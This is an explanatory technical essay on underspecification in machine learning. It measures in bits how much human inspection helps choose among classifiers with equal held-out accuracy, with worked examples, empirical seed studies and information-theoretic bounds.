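# How many bits human judgment adds when choosing among classifiers that fit the same data

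## The problem of choosing among equally accurate classifiers, and what a bit measures

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into cows and camels, chest X-rays into healthy and diseased, or defendants into likely and unlikely to reoffend. Machine learning builds classifiers from examples instead of hand-written rules, and many different classifiers usually fit the same examples. Classifiers that score equally well on an ordinary test can behave very differently in use, so whoever deploys one has to choose on grounds other than the score. In principle, one can measure human judgment's contribution to that choice in bits, the unit information theory uses for how far a set of possibilities has narrowed.

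### Training, testing and use

A developer begins with a training set, a collection of inputs paired with their correct labels. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs match those labels. A good match alone is weak evidence that the model will work on new inputs, because a flexible enough model can reproduce its examples, including their accidental features, and be useless on anything else. Nannen (2010), in *A Short Introduction to Model Selection, Kolmogorov Complexity and Minimum Description Length*, demonstrates this problem, called overfitting, with curve fitting. He fitted polynomials of rising degree to 300 noisy points along a smooth curve and measured their error on 3,000 further points. This error fell from 18 for a flat line to 2.7 at degree 43, then rose sharply at higher degrees, even though the fit to the original 300 points kept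 improving.

The standard protection is to keep some labelled examples out of training and measure accuracy on them afterwards. Developers usually choose these held-out examples by splitting all the data they have collected at random, so that they resemble the training examples in every other respect. Statisticians call such a sample independent and identically distributed, or iid.

Because of that resemblance, a high held-out score supports predictions about future inputs that come from the same source in the same way, but not about the deployment distribution, meaning the inputs the classifier will meet in use, if those differ. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from marks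 such as a metal token visible on the scan. It could then predict pneumonia fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate while hardly detecting the disease itself.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The usual, simpler illustration is a collection of photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, *Invariant Risk Minimization*, 2019). A neural network trained on it fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". The same worry applies to real wildlife photographs, because a camera trap stays in one place and its background hardly changes. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) gathered images from twenty camera traps to measure how well recognition carries over to unfamiliar places.

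Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use a stricter version in which every photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. Two classifiers achieve perfect accuracy on these photographs, one by recognizing the animal and the other by recognizing the background. They disagree only on pictures like a cow in the desert, and the collection has none.

Suppose the developer gathers a million more photographs in the same way. Every one shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, so both classifiers get them all right and the developer is exactly as uncertain as before. Holding some of the million back as a test doesn't reduce the uncertainty either. Geirhos and colleagues observe much the same in real datasets, where opportunities for such shortcuts remain even when the dataset grows by orders of magnitude.

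A different kind of data does help. Lee and colleagues point out that one labelled photograph of a cow in the desert is enough to tell a classifier that relies on cow-shape from one that relies on green pasture. A record of where each picture came from can also help, though less directly. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in green pasture, against 90% in another's. The link between cow and green varies, which is a reason to distrust it, while the link between cow and cow-shape holds in both places. Random shuffling, which makes held-out data a fair test, discards the record of where each picture came from. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies the method of Arjovsky and colleagues to text, states that the method succeeds only if the data already contain such variation. Its experiments create the variation deliberately,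 with training sets in which the misleading cue is stronger or weaker.

Real collections are seldom this strict. If one cow in a hundred stands on sand, the background classifier loses a little accuracy on held-out data, but the animal classifier may lose as much on blurred or distant animals, leaving the two with equal overall accuracy. A small part of the data then contains the evidence that separates them. To find it, someone has to suspect the background and sort the photographs by it, and the accuracy figure gives no reason for that suspicion.

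### Underspecification and the Rashomon set

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this condition its current name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many classifiers with equally strong held-out performance. This is a problem when those classifiers behave differently on other data, because a procedure that selects only for held-out performance will return an arbitrary one. The effect appears in trained systems from several fields, and some classifiers differ only because their training started from different random numbers.

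D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data favor the wrong rule. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflects the doctors' judgment, which may draw on information missing from the image, so a classifier that ignores it will be less accurate on held-out data from the training distribution. Under underspecification, a classifier that will hold up in deployment can score as well on held-out data as those that will not, and the only difficulty is finding it.

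Statisticians had noticed the multiplicity long before. Breiman (2001) called it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts and tell very different stories. His plainest case is a regression that may use any five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and generally many of the resulting equations fit within 1% of the best one while giving different accounts of which variables matter. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, credits Fisher and colleagues with the name "Rashomon set" for the models concerned. In symbols, if L(f) is the error of a model f on the data, F is the family of models under consideration and ε is a small tolerance, the set is

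{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best model in F) + ε }.

Definitions vary in detail. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) measures the tolerance ε from a satisfactory reference model instead of the best one, and lets its size depend on the application. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) lets the members match on several performance measures at once.

Nobody can list the whole Rashomon set for a neural network. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore uses an "empirical" Rashomon set, built by training the same architecture many times under different random conditions and keeping the models that come close to the best. The candidate pool, the set of trained classifiers from which someone must pick one, is a set of this kind. A statement such as "one in eight is good" then describes what a particular training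 procedure tends to produce, not all the classifiers that would fit. A classifier that relies on the animal may exist in theory but never appear in the pool, and then even careful inspection will not find it.

Equally accurate classifiers can give different answers, even on held-out data. Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate can err on entirely different inputs and so disagree on as many as 10% of all inputs. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes equally accurate models as prevalent in noisy tasks such as predicting reoffending, where a defendant's rating can depend on which model a court uses. These disagreements are of limited help in choosing a classifier, because one model's errors offset the other's when total scores are compared, and the totals don't show which errors will become more common in deployment.

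D'Amour compares the situation to a causal question that the available data cannot settle because several causal explanations fit the same observations. Averaging contradictory explanations rarely yields the true one, and he expects averaging classifiers to work no better. He argues for closer engagement with the problem through explicit requirements, domain knowledge, and better-designed data collection. All of these come from people, but D'Amour does not quantify how much they contribute.

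### The bit

The unit for such a number is the bit, which comes from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon took the word from J. W. Tukey. One bit halves the number of possibilities. A teleprinter with 32 equally likely symbols transmits 5 bits per symbol, because five halvings reduce 32 possibilities to 1. In general, picking one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. For Breiman's 140,000 regressions, that is about 17 bits, so 17 or, at worst, 18 well-chosen yes-or-no answers would identify any one of them.

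Shannon preferred the logarithm of the number of possibilities to the number itself partly because logarithms add when the numbers multiply. Two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one, and they do when measured in bits, even though the number of possible patterns is squared. When choosing a classifier, we can likewise add the bits that different sources contribute, provided the sources do not repeat the same information.

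When the options are not equally likely, the number of bits depends on which one turns out to be true. An option with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so rare outcomes carry more. The average over all the options is the entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one option is certain, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when all n options are equally likely.

### Sixty-four candidates

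Suppose a developer trains the same network 64 times on the cow and camel photographs, changing only the random starting point. All 64 candidates score 95% on held-out data. In deployment, where the animals appear on many kinds of ground, 8 of them will score 90% and the other 56 will score 60%, but nobody knows which are which.

The 8 good candidates go mostly by the animal and the 56 bad ones mostly by the background. A score of 60% is about what a background classifier would get if 61 in every 100 deployment photographs showed the animal on its customary terrain and the classifier misread the terrain one time in twenty. A developer who picks at random can expect

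(8 × 90% + 56 × 60%) / 64 = 63.75%.

A good candidate scores 26.25 percentage points more than that, which is the most any method of choosing from this pool can gain on average. Taking a vote among all the candidates would not remove the need to choose, since the 56 others would usually outvote the 8 good ones. Similarly, in the systems that D'Amour and colleagues studied, averaged models could do worse than their best single member on stress tests, which use inputs built or selected to show what a classifier relies on.

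Any of the 8 good candidates out of 64 will do, so the developer lacks log₂(1/q) = 3 bits, where q = 8/64 = 1/8 is the share of good candidates. Naming one particular candidate would take log₂ 64 = 6 bits, but the extra 3 bits would only settle which of the eight to take, and all eight score the same. A complete list of the good candidates would take about 32 bits, since there are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 out of 64, and the developer doesn't need most of that information.

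Narrowing the pool by these 3 bits helps only to the extent that it removes a larger share of the bad candidates than of the good ones. A developer who discards half the pool at random also narrows it by one bit, but on average one in eight of the remaining candidates is still good. Three such halvings leave 8 candidates and an expected accuracy of 63.75%, the same as at the start.

Entropy also limits how much information a single judgment can provide on average. Suppose an infallible inspector judges one candidate chosen at random. The verdict "good" has probability 1/8 and provides 3 bits, which is all the information the developer lacks. The verdict "bad" has probability 7/8 and provides 0.19 bits. The average is 0.54 bits, so even an infallible inspector usually has to examine several candidates to find a good one.

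More photographs of cows on grass supply none of the 3 bits. A person might supply some of them by labelling a few pictures from the place where the classifier will work, by checking which parts of an image affect its output, by pasting a cow onto sand to see whether the answer changes, or by knowing that a cow on a beach is still a cow. A person can also do harm if the classifiers that rely on the background look more convincing than those that rely on the animal. A person's confidence doesn't measure their contribution, because someone who contributes nothing may feel just as sure. No single published work appears to establish how many of the 3 bits a person can supply, where those bits come from, and how to verify the count.

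## Measuring how much the training data leaves undecided

In the cow and camel example, 8 of the 64 candidates were good, and good candidates scored 30 points higher than bad ones in deployment. Those numbers were assumed, but for a real pool someone has to measure both the share of good candidates and the spread in deployment accuracy. If the share is q, choosing a good candidate takes log₂(1/q) bits. The spread determines how much accuracy those bits can add, since even a perfect choice gains nothing when all the candidates do equally well.

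### Retraining with only the seed changed

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, which are all determined by a number called the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues retrain a network many times, usually changing only the seed, and confirm that the copies have nearly equal held-out accuracy. They then measure how much the copies' scores vary on stress tests. They also check whether copies with slightly better held-out accuracy do better on the stress tests, because then the copies were not really equal and held-out accuracy could be used to help choose among them. Finally, they check that the copies differ systematically and not just by chance. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) builds similar pools of networks for medical imaging, with 50 per dataset and architecture that differ only in the random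 starting weights of their last layer.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on held-out photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On brightened versions, the average was 60.7% and the standard deviation 0.3 points. Held-out accuracy did not detectably predict accuracy on any of these altered photographs. The spread in accuracy among copies depends heavily on how deployment differs from training, so a developer who tests the wrong kind of change learns little about the spread in deployment.

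Their medical evidence is weaker. Ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera not used in training than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of images from that camera does not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Ten classifiers of skin conditions seemed to vary more on some skin types than on others, but chance could explain the variation in three of the four types tested, and the evidence for the fourth was modest (p = 0.03).

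The same team also trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times by training it further on a particular task. In one task, the models rated how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They differed much more in their use of gender stereotypes, such as rating a sentence about a doctor as closer to one about a man than to one about a woman. The correlation between these differences in ratings and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

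Models with the same accuracy can make different errors, so Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022), in *Representational Multiplicity Should Be Exposed, Not Eliminated*, measure how much the predictions for each input vary between seeds. D'Amour and colleagues tested their ResNet-50 copies on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that vary the setting and position of familiar objects. The copies averaged 25.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of just 0.2 points, yet two copies typically disagreed on 51% of the pictures. Such copies are interchangeable if only total accuracy matters, but if some errors are worse than others, the definition of a good candidate has to take that into account. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* distinguishes the number of near-optimal models from how much their predictions differ and how much they rely on different input features.

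D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative, and they expect varying the learning rate, the optimizer and other settings to reveal a far larger set of equally accurate classifiers.

### Ten thousand seeds

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. Their accuracy averaged 90.02% and ranged from 89.01% for the worst random seed to 90.83% for the best. Picking the best of the 10,000 amounts to about 13.3 bits of selection, and it raised measured accuracy 0.81 percentage points above the average. Picard warned that computer vision researchers would treat the gap between the best and worst seeds as a significant improvement, and concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

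Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that fully trained networks that did better on some test images were barely better on others. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for 64 passes through the data and split the test images into two halves. Selecting the best quarter of networks on one half takes 2 bits, and those networks beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. The single best network on the first half did no better than average on the second.

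The measured scores vary mostly because a test set is finite. Suppose each network's errors on different images are like independent tosses of biased coins. Some networks will then get more of the n test images right by luck, even though all are equally good. Jordan subtracts this luck from the measured variance:

real variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × [measured variance − (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

Here pᵢ is the share of networks that get image i wrong. For the fully trained networks, the measured standard deviation is 0.15 points, but the real one is 0.033. If real accuracy follows a bell curve with that spread, the truly best of 10,000 networks would beat the average by only about 0.13 points. Some of Picard's 0.81 points may still be real, because his training runs were short and Jordan found a real standard deviation of 0.52 points after only four passes.

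The differences were larger when the test distribution changed. Jordan trained 1,000 ImageNet networks and estimated a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs but 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings. A developer can apply the same correction to deployment data to avoid mistaking a lucky score for a good classifier.

### Larger differences in language models

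McCoy, Min and Linzen found much larger differences in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned 100 copies of the same BERT model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. Held-out accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. They then tested the copies on HANS, a stress test for models that rely on crude rules, such as assuming that a sentence follows from any other that contains the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on sentences of this kind ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, where guessing would give 50%. Choosing the best copy instead of a random one would gain an average of 47 points on these sentences. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own 100 models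 and found almost no correlation between held-out accuracy and HANS accuracy.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, varied the seed in pretraining, the stage of training before fine-tuning. They pretrained 278 small language models on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities, without giving the coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test questions mixed the two regions. The models' pretraining losses, which measure how badly they fitted the data, were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%.

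Fifteen of the 278 models reached at least 30%. If that is the threshold for a good candidate, q is 5.4% and 4.2 bits are needed. A 40% threshold, which only three models reached, requires 6.5 bits. An estimate of q therefore means little unless the threshold is stated with it. Pretraining loss barely helped identify the fifteen, since only two of them were among the 27 models with the lowest loss. A simple test of the models' internal representations before fine-tuning did better, with seven of the fifteen in its top tenth. Restricting the choice to that tenth raises the share of good candidates from about one in 19 to one in 4.

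Evidence is mixed on whether larger models differ less across random seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that late in training, predictions from different seeds become more alike again in larger models but never in smaller ones. Agreement was less reliable on rare words and on words that carry content. Yang and Park fine-tuned two sizes of Pythia, a family of public language models, on invented facts, using ten seeds for each size, and asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across seeds for models with 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% for models with 410 million. The spread did not shrink with size in this test, though ten seeds at two sizes cannot establish a trend.

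Scores other than held-out accuracy can be just as uninformative. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that adjust themselves to unlabelled pictures by making their predictions more confident. Five runs of one method with different random seeds ended with almost the same average confidence score on blurred photographs, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

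### Many seeds, few distinct classifiers

Training with 64 seeds may produce fewer than 64 distinct classifiers. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) blended the weights of pairs of McCoy and colleagues' 100 models in varying proportions and measured the loss of each blend. The models fell into two clusters. Blends within a cluster kept a low loss, while blends across clusters had a higher loss than either original. Models in the smaller cluster behaved as if a sentence were an unordered bag of words, while those in the larger one took account of syntax. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes this division as essentially the same as sorting the models by their HANS scores.

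Choosing one model from 100 takes 6.6 bits, but choosing between two clusters takes at most one. More than one bit may be useful, because models near the boundary behave a little like those in the other cluster. Even so, log₂ N, where N is the number of seeds, greatly overstates the choice this pool offers. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) showed that similarity also has a benefit, because it lets developers compare more classifiers on one test set without overfitting to it.

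Friedman and Dieng's *The Vendi Score* (2022) offers a way to calculate an effective pool size. The score measures diversity in collections of data, but the same calculation works for classifiers if we define the similarity of two classifiers as the share of inputs on which they agree. We arrange the similarities of all N classifiers in a square table, divide every entry by N and find the table's eigenvalues λᵢ, which are non-negative and sum to 1. The effective number is then

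exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains that the result is N when all N items are completely different and 1 when they are all identical. Its base-2 logarithm is the entropy of the eigenvalues in bits.

Suppose the 8 good candidates in the cow and camel pool always agree with one another, as do the 56 bad ones, and no good candidate agrees with a bad one. The eigenvalues are 1/8 and 7/8, and the entropy is 0.54 bits. The effective pool size is about 1.5, which is below 2 because one group is much larger than the other. The developer still needs 3 bits, because log₂(1/q) depends on how rare good candidates are, while the effective size describes the diversity of the whole pool. A small effective size is therefore no reason to stop looking for a rare good candidate.

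The answer also depends on which inputs we use to measure agreement. Pairs of McCoy and colleagues' 100 models agreed on 93.1% of held-out examples on average, so the effective size of the whole pool is at most 1.8. On held-out data, the 100 models are hardly more diverse than one, even though their HANS scores differ greatly. It makes more sense to measure agreement on inputs from the setting where the classifier will be used, which requires no labels. If the candidates still agree on nearly everything, more seeds may add little, and the developer may do better to train candidates to disagree.

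### Pools with no good candidate

Every model McCoy and colleagues tested failed on some kinds of sentence. For one kind, the models had to judge whether "The senators were helped by the managers" implies that the senators helped the managers. The best of the 100 models answered 4% of these questions correctly. The same models scored at least 99% on passive sentences where the second sentence does follow, so they were almost always answering that it follows. If a good candidate is one that does better than guessing on these questions, q is zero in this pool and log₂(1/q) is infinite, so no inspector can pick a good candidate from it.

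A pool can lack good candidates by chance. If each training run produces a good candidate with probability q, then N independent runs produce none with probability (1 − q)^N. At Yang and Park's rate of 5.4%, a pool of ten would contain no good candidate 57% of the time, and a pool of 64 only 3% of the time. Three of their 278 models met the higher bar, and at that rate even a pool of 64 would contain none about half the time. In such cases, training more candidates helps.

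Inspection won't help if the training procedure cannot produce a good candidate. Yang and Park also pretrained models on data in which no statement related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. None of 30 fine-tuning runs from these models reached 20.5% on the mixed questions, while 62 of the 278 ordinary models exceeded that score. Adding the missing statements in further fine-tuning did not fix the models. When a reasonably large sample contains no good candidate, the developer should suspect the training data or the architecture before inspecting more candidates.

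### Estimating q from a labelled sample

To estimate q, a developer can collect a random sample of inputs from deployment, label them once, and run every candidate on them. With enough labels to grade the whole pool reliably, the developer could pick the best candidate without an inspector. The estimate is more useful when the developer grades only a random part of a very large pool, wants to predict what the same training procedure will produce next time, or needs an answer key for scoring an inspector.

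In the cow and camel example, suppose the developer labels 20 deployment photographs and passes any candidate that gets at least 16 right. A good candidate, with 90% accuracy, passes 95.7% of the time, and a bad one, with 60% accuracy, passes 5.1% of the time. On average, about 7.7 good candidates and 2.9 bad ones pass. The share that pass is then 16.4%, which overstates the true q of 12.5%. If r is the share that pass, a the chance that a good candidate passes and b the chance that a bad one does, the correction is

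q ≈ (r − b)/(a − b),

which gives 12.5% again. In practice a and b are themselves estimates, which adds to the uncertainty.

The correction works on average, but it can fail badly in a single sample when the candidates resemble one another. If the 56 bad candidates all rely on the background, they classify the same photographs correctly, so they will all pass on a sample that happens to contain many cows on grass. If the bad candidates were identical, about one sample in 20 would make the whole pool look good. Labelling 50 photographs and requiring 39 correct answers reduces this risk to about one in 175, while a good candidate still passes more than 99% of the time.

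Even with perfect grading, q is uncertain when the graded candidates are only a sample of what the training procedure can produce. The table shows the size of this uncertainty. The intervals use Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions, except in the row with no good candidates. In that row, the upper limit is the value of q at which a sample of 64 would have a 5% chance of containing no good candidates.

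| Good candidates found | Estimated q | 95% interval for q | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 64 | 12.5% | 6.5% to 22.8% | 3.0 (2.1 to 4.0) |
| 1 of 64 | 1.6% | 0.3% to 8.3% | 6.0 (3.6 to 8.5) |
| 0 of 64 | 0% | 0% to 4.6% | about 4.5 or more |
| 15 of 278 (Yang and Park, at least 30% accuracy) | 5.4% | 3.3% to 8.7% | 4.2 (3.5 to 4.9) |
| 3 of 278 (the same models, at least 40%) | 1.1% | 0.4% to 3.1% | 6.5 (5.0 to 8.1) |

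The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many good candidates the developer finds, and only indirectly on how many the developer tests. If k candidates are good, the standard error of the estimated number of bits is roughly 1.44 × √((1 − q)/k). Reducing it to half a bit takes about eight good candidates, which means training and grading about 80 candidates if one in ten is good, or about 8,000 if one in a thousand is.

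These figures assume that the candidates come from independent training runs. Candidates fine-tuned from one pretrained model are not independent, because they share whatever that model learned. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, models from the same pretraining run tended to behave alike, and Yang and Park found that the pretraining seed usually mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. A hundred fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model can therefore give a precise estimate of q for that model but little information about q for another.

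## Turning a verdict into bits, and bits into accuracy

Choosing a good candidate from the cow and camel pool takes 3 bits, because one candidate in eight is good. An inspector judges one candidate at a time, and some of the verdicts are wrong. To convert verdicts into bits, we need to know how often the inspector passes a good candidate and how often they pass a bad one.

Suppose an inspector passes 80% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones. These rates are hypothetical but plausible. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers judging which of two summaries of an online post was better agreed with the researchers 78% of the time. Judging a classifier is a different task, and people may be much worse at it.

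### What a pass is worth

A good candidate is four times as likely to pass as a bad one, so a pass carries log₂(80/20) = 2 bits of evidence. Evidence acts on odds. The pool starts with 8 good candidates to 56 bad ones, or 1 to 7. A pass multiplies these odds by 4, so a random candidate that passes is good with odds of 4 to 7, a probability of 36%. Its expected accuracy is

(4/11) × 90% + (7/11) × 60% = 70.9%,

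up from 63.75% for a candidate that nobody has inspected. A rejection divides the odds by 4, to 1 to 28, which leaves a 3% chance that the candidate is good.

Counting candidates gives the same answer. On average, 6.4 of the 8 good candidates and 11.2 of the 56 bad ones pass. Most candidates that pass are bad, even though the inspector judges four in five correctly, because bad candidates outnumber good ones seven to one.

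The 3 bits needed measure the rise in the share of good candidates from one in eight to all of them. A pass gives 2 bits of evidence but covers only 1.54 of those 3 bits, because it raises the share from 12.5% to 36.4%, a factor of 2.9. Three bits of evidence would bring the odds only to 8 to 7, slightly better than even, and no finite amount would make the developer certain.

### Selection, evidence and mutual information

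Bits of selection measure how far a choice narrows the pool, whether or not it narrows it well. This inspector passes 27.5% of all candidates, which is log₂(1/0.275) = 1.86 bits of selection. But the inspector also throws out a fifth of the good candidates, at a cost of log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits. The difference is 1.54 bits, exactly the rise in the share of good candidates. The same subtraction works for any inspector:

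log₂(share good after ÷ share good before) = log₂(1 ÷ share of all that pass) − log₂(1 ÷ share of good that pass)

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty across the possible verdicts. A random candidate has a 12.5% chance of being good, which corresponds to 0.54 bits of entropy. A rejection lowers the entropy to 0.22 bits, while a pass raises it to 0.95 bits because the chance of being good rises to 36%, which is closer to 50%. Rejections make up 72.5% of verdicts, so the average entropy after a verdict is 0.42 bits. A verdict therefore provides only about 0.13 bits of mutual information, compared with 0.54 for an infallible inspector.

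The three quantities can come apart completely, as some other inspectors show.

| Inspector passes | Bits of selection | Bits of evidence in a pass | Mutual information per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of good, 20% of bad | 1.86 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 50% of good, 50% of bad | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4% of good, 1% of bad | 6.2 | 2 | 0.004 |
| all of the good, none of the bad | 3 | unlimited | 0.54 |

An inspector who tosses a coin halves the pool without making the remaining candidates any more likely to be good. A strict inspector who passes 4% of good candidates and 1% of bad ones scores high on bits of selection, but a pass from this inspector is no more convincing than one from the 80/20 inspector. In a pool of 64, there is also a 41% chance that the strict inspector passes nothing. A claim that someone's judgment is worth a certain number of bits therefore means little unless we know which quantity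 the bits measure.

### Several inspectors

Bits of evidence add when inspectors err independently. Two passes give 4 bits and multiply the odds by 16, and three give 6 bits and multiply them by 64.

| Passes required | Candidates left of 64 | Bits of selection | Bits of evidence | Chance of a good candidate | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 12.5% | 63.75% |
| 1 | 17.6 | 1.86 | 2 | 36% | 71% |
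| 2 | 7.4 | 3.12 | 4 | 70% | 81% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.82 | 6 | 90% | 87% |

The last two columns describe a randomly drawn candidate that passes. Picking among the candidates that pass in a particular pool of 64 raises the chance of getting a good one by a percentage point or two.

Requiring three passes takes fewer than three verdicts per candidate, because most candidates fail the first inspection and need no other. A developer who takes candidates one at a time examines about 14 of them, and collects about 20 verdicts, before one passes all three inspectors. A second inspector's verdict on a candidate that has already passed once provides 0.26 bits of mutual information, twice as much as a verdict on a candidate no one has inspected.

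Verdicts are independent if, among candidates of the same kind (all good or all bad), one inspector's verdict doesn't help predict another's. Two people working in separate rooms can still give dependent verdicts if both look at the same heat map and it fails to show the same flaw. Suppose that all the inspectors reach the same verdict for a shared reason like this on a random half of the candidates, and judge independently on the other half. Each inspector still passes 80% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones. A candidate with two passes now has a 46% chance of being good, instead of the 70% it would have if all verdicts were independent. With three passes the chance is 47% instead of 90%, and the expected accuracy is 74%. The third pass adds 0.07 bits of evidence instead of 2. A fourth would slightly lower the chance, because agreement among that many inspectors mostly suggests that they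 all looked at the same thing.

How much real judges share their errors has to be measured. In the summarization study, groups of at least three labelers agreed with the researchers 84% of the time, against 78% for single labelers. If three labelers erred independently, a majority vote would reach 87%. With a standard error of about 3 points, we cannot tell whether shared errors explain the shortfall. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for automatic judges that score a language model's answers. If the judges' errors are unbiased, averaging more judges' scores approaches the result of using a perfect judge, but averaging does not remove errors the judges share.

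### Russo and Zou's inequality

The inspector calculations give an accuracy only because we know the pool and the inspector in detail. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2016) provides a more general limit, though it addresses a different problem. Russo and Zou studied analysts who run many analyses on one dataset and then choose which result to report. They wanted to know how much better that result tends to look than it would on fresh data.

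Write φᵢ for the result of analysis i, μᵢ for its expected value and T for the analysis the analyst picks. Then

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2 I(T; φ)).

I(T; φ) is the mutual information between the choice and the whole list of results, measured in nats. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, nats. Each φᵢ must be σ-sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that large deviations from its expected value are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Any φᵢ confined to a range of width w satisfies this with σ = w/2.

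In Russo and Zou's use, φᵢ could be a classifier's error on a finite sample and μᵢ its true error. The left side is then overfitting, and I(T; φ) measures how much the choice depended on chance features of the sample. If someone chooses before seeing the results, I = 0 and there is no bias. Picking the highest of m independent results, each equally likely to be the highest, gives I = ln m. For normally distributed results, the bound σ√(2 ln m) approaches the true bias as m grows. This version is the basis for correcting scores on reused evaluation data.

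The proof uses the fact that shifting an average away from its expected value takes information. Let Δᵢ be the average amount by which φᵢ exceeds μᵢ when T = i. Mutual information is the average divergence between the distribution of results given the choice and their unconditional distribution. By a standard bound, the divergence when T = i is at least λΔᵢ − ln E[exp(λ(φᵢ − μᵢ))] for any number λ. The sub-Gaussian condition makes this at least λΔᵢ − λ²σ²/2, which is largest at λ = Δᵢ/σ², where it equals Δᵢ²/(2σ²) nats. Averaging over the choices gives I ≥ E[Δ_T²]/(2σ²). The inequality follows because the average of a square is at least the square of the average.

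### The same inequality as a limit on gain

This proof does not require φ to be a noisy measurement, so φᵢ can instead be candidate i's true accuracy in deployment. That accuracy is random from the developer's point of view because nobody knows which candidates are good. Each μᵢ is then 63.75%, the expected accuracy of a random pick. E[φ_T − μ_T], which was the bias in the first use, is now the expected gain from choosing with knowledge instead of at random.

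Take an infallible inspector who picks one of the 8 good candidates at random. Before anyone knows which are good, the choice could fall on any of the 64, an entropy of 6 bits. Once we know which are good, 3 bits of entropy remain. The choice therefore carries 3 bits, or 2.08 nats, about which candidates are good. True accuracy is either 60% or 90%, so σ = 0.15, and the gain is at most

0.15 × √(2 × 2.08) = 0.306,

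or about 31 percentage points. The actual gain is 26.25.

For fallible inspectors, the information in the choice depends on p, the chance that the chosen candidate is good, and on q, the share of good candidates at the start:

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) bits.

| How the developer chooses | Bits in the choice | Largest possible gain (points) | Actual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
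| Candidate with one pass | 0.27 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Candidate with two passes | 1.26 | 19.8 | 17.1 |
| Candidate with three passes | 2.26 | 26.5 | 23.3 |
| Infallible inspector | 3.00 | 30.6 | 26.25 |

Most of the slack comes from σ. The value 0.15 is valid for any pool with accuracies between 60% and 90%, but this pool has seven bad candidates for every good one. Russo and Zou quote a sharper constant for two-valued quantities, √((1 − 2q)/(2 ln((1 − q)/q))) times the distance between the values, where q is here the fraction of good candidates. With q = 1/8, this gives σ = 0.132 and a limit of 26.9 points for the infallible inspector, barely above the true gain. Unlike 0.15, which depends only on the range, this value requires knowing q.

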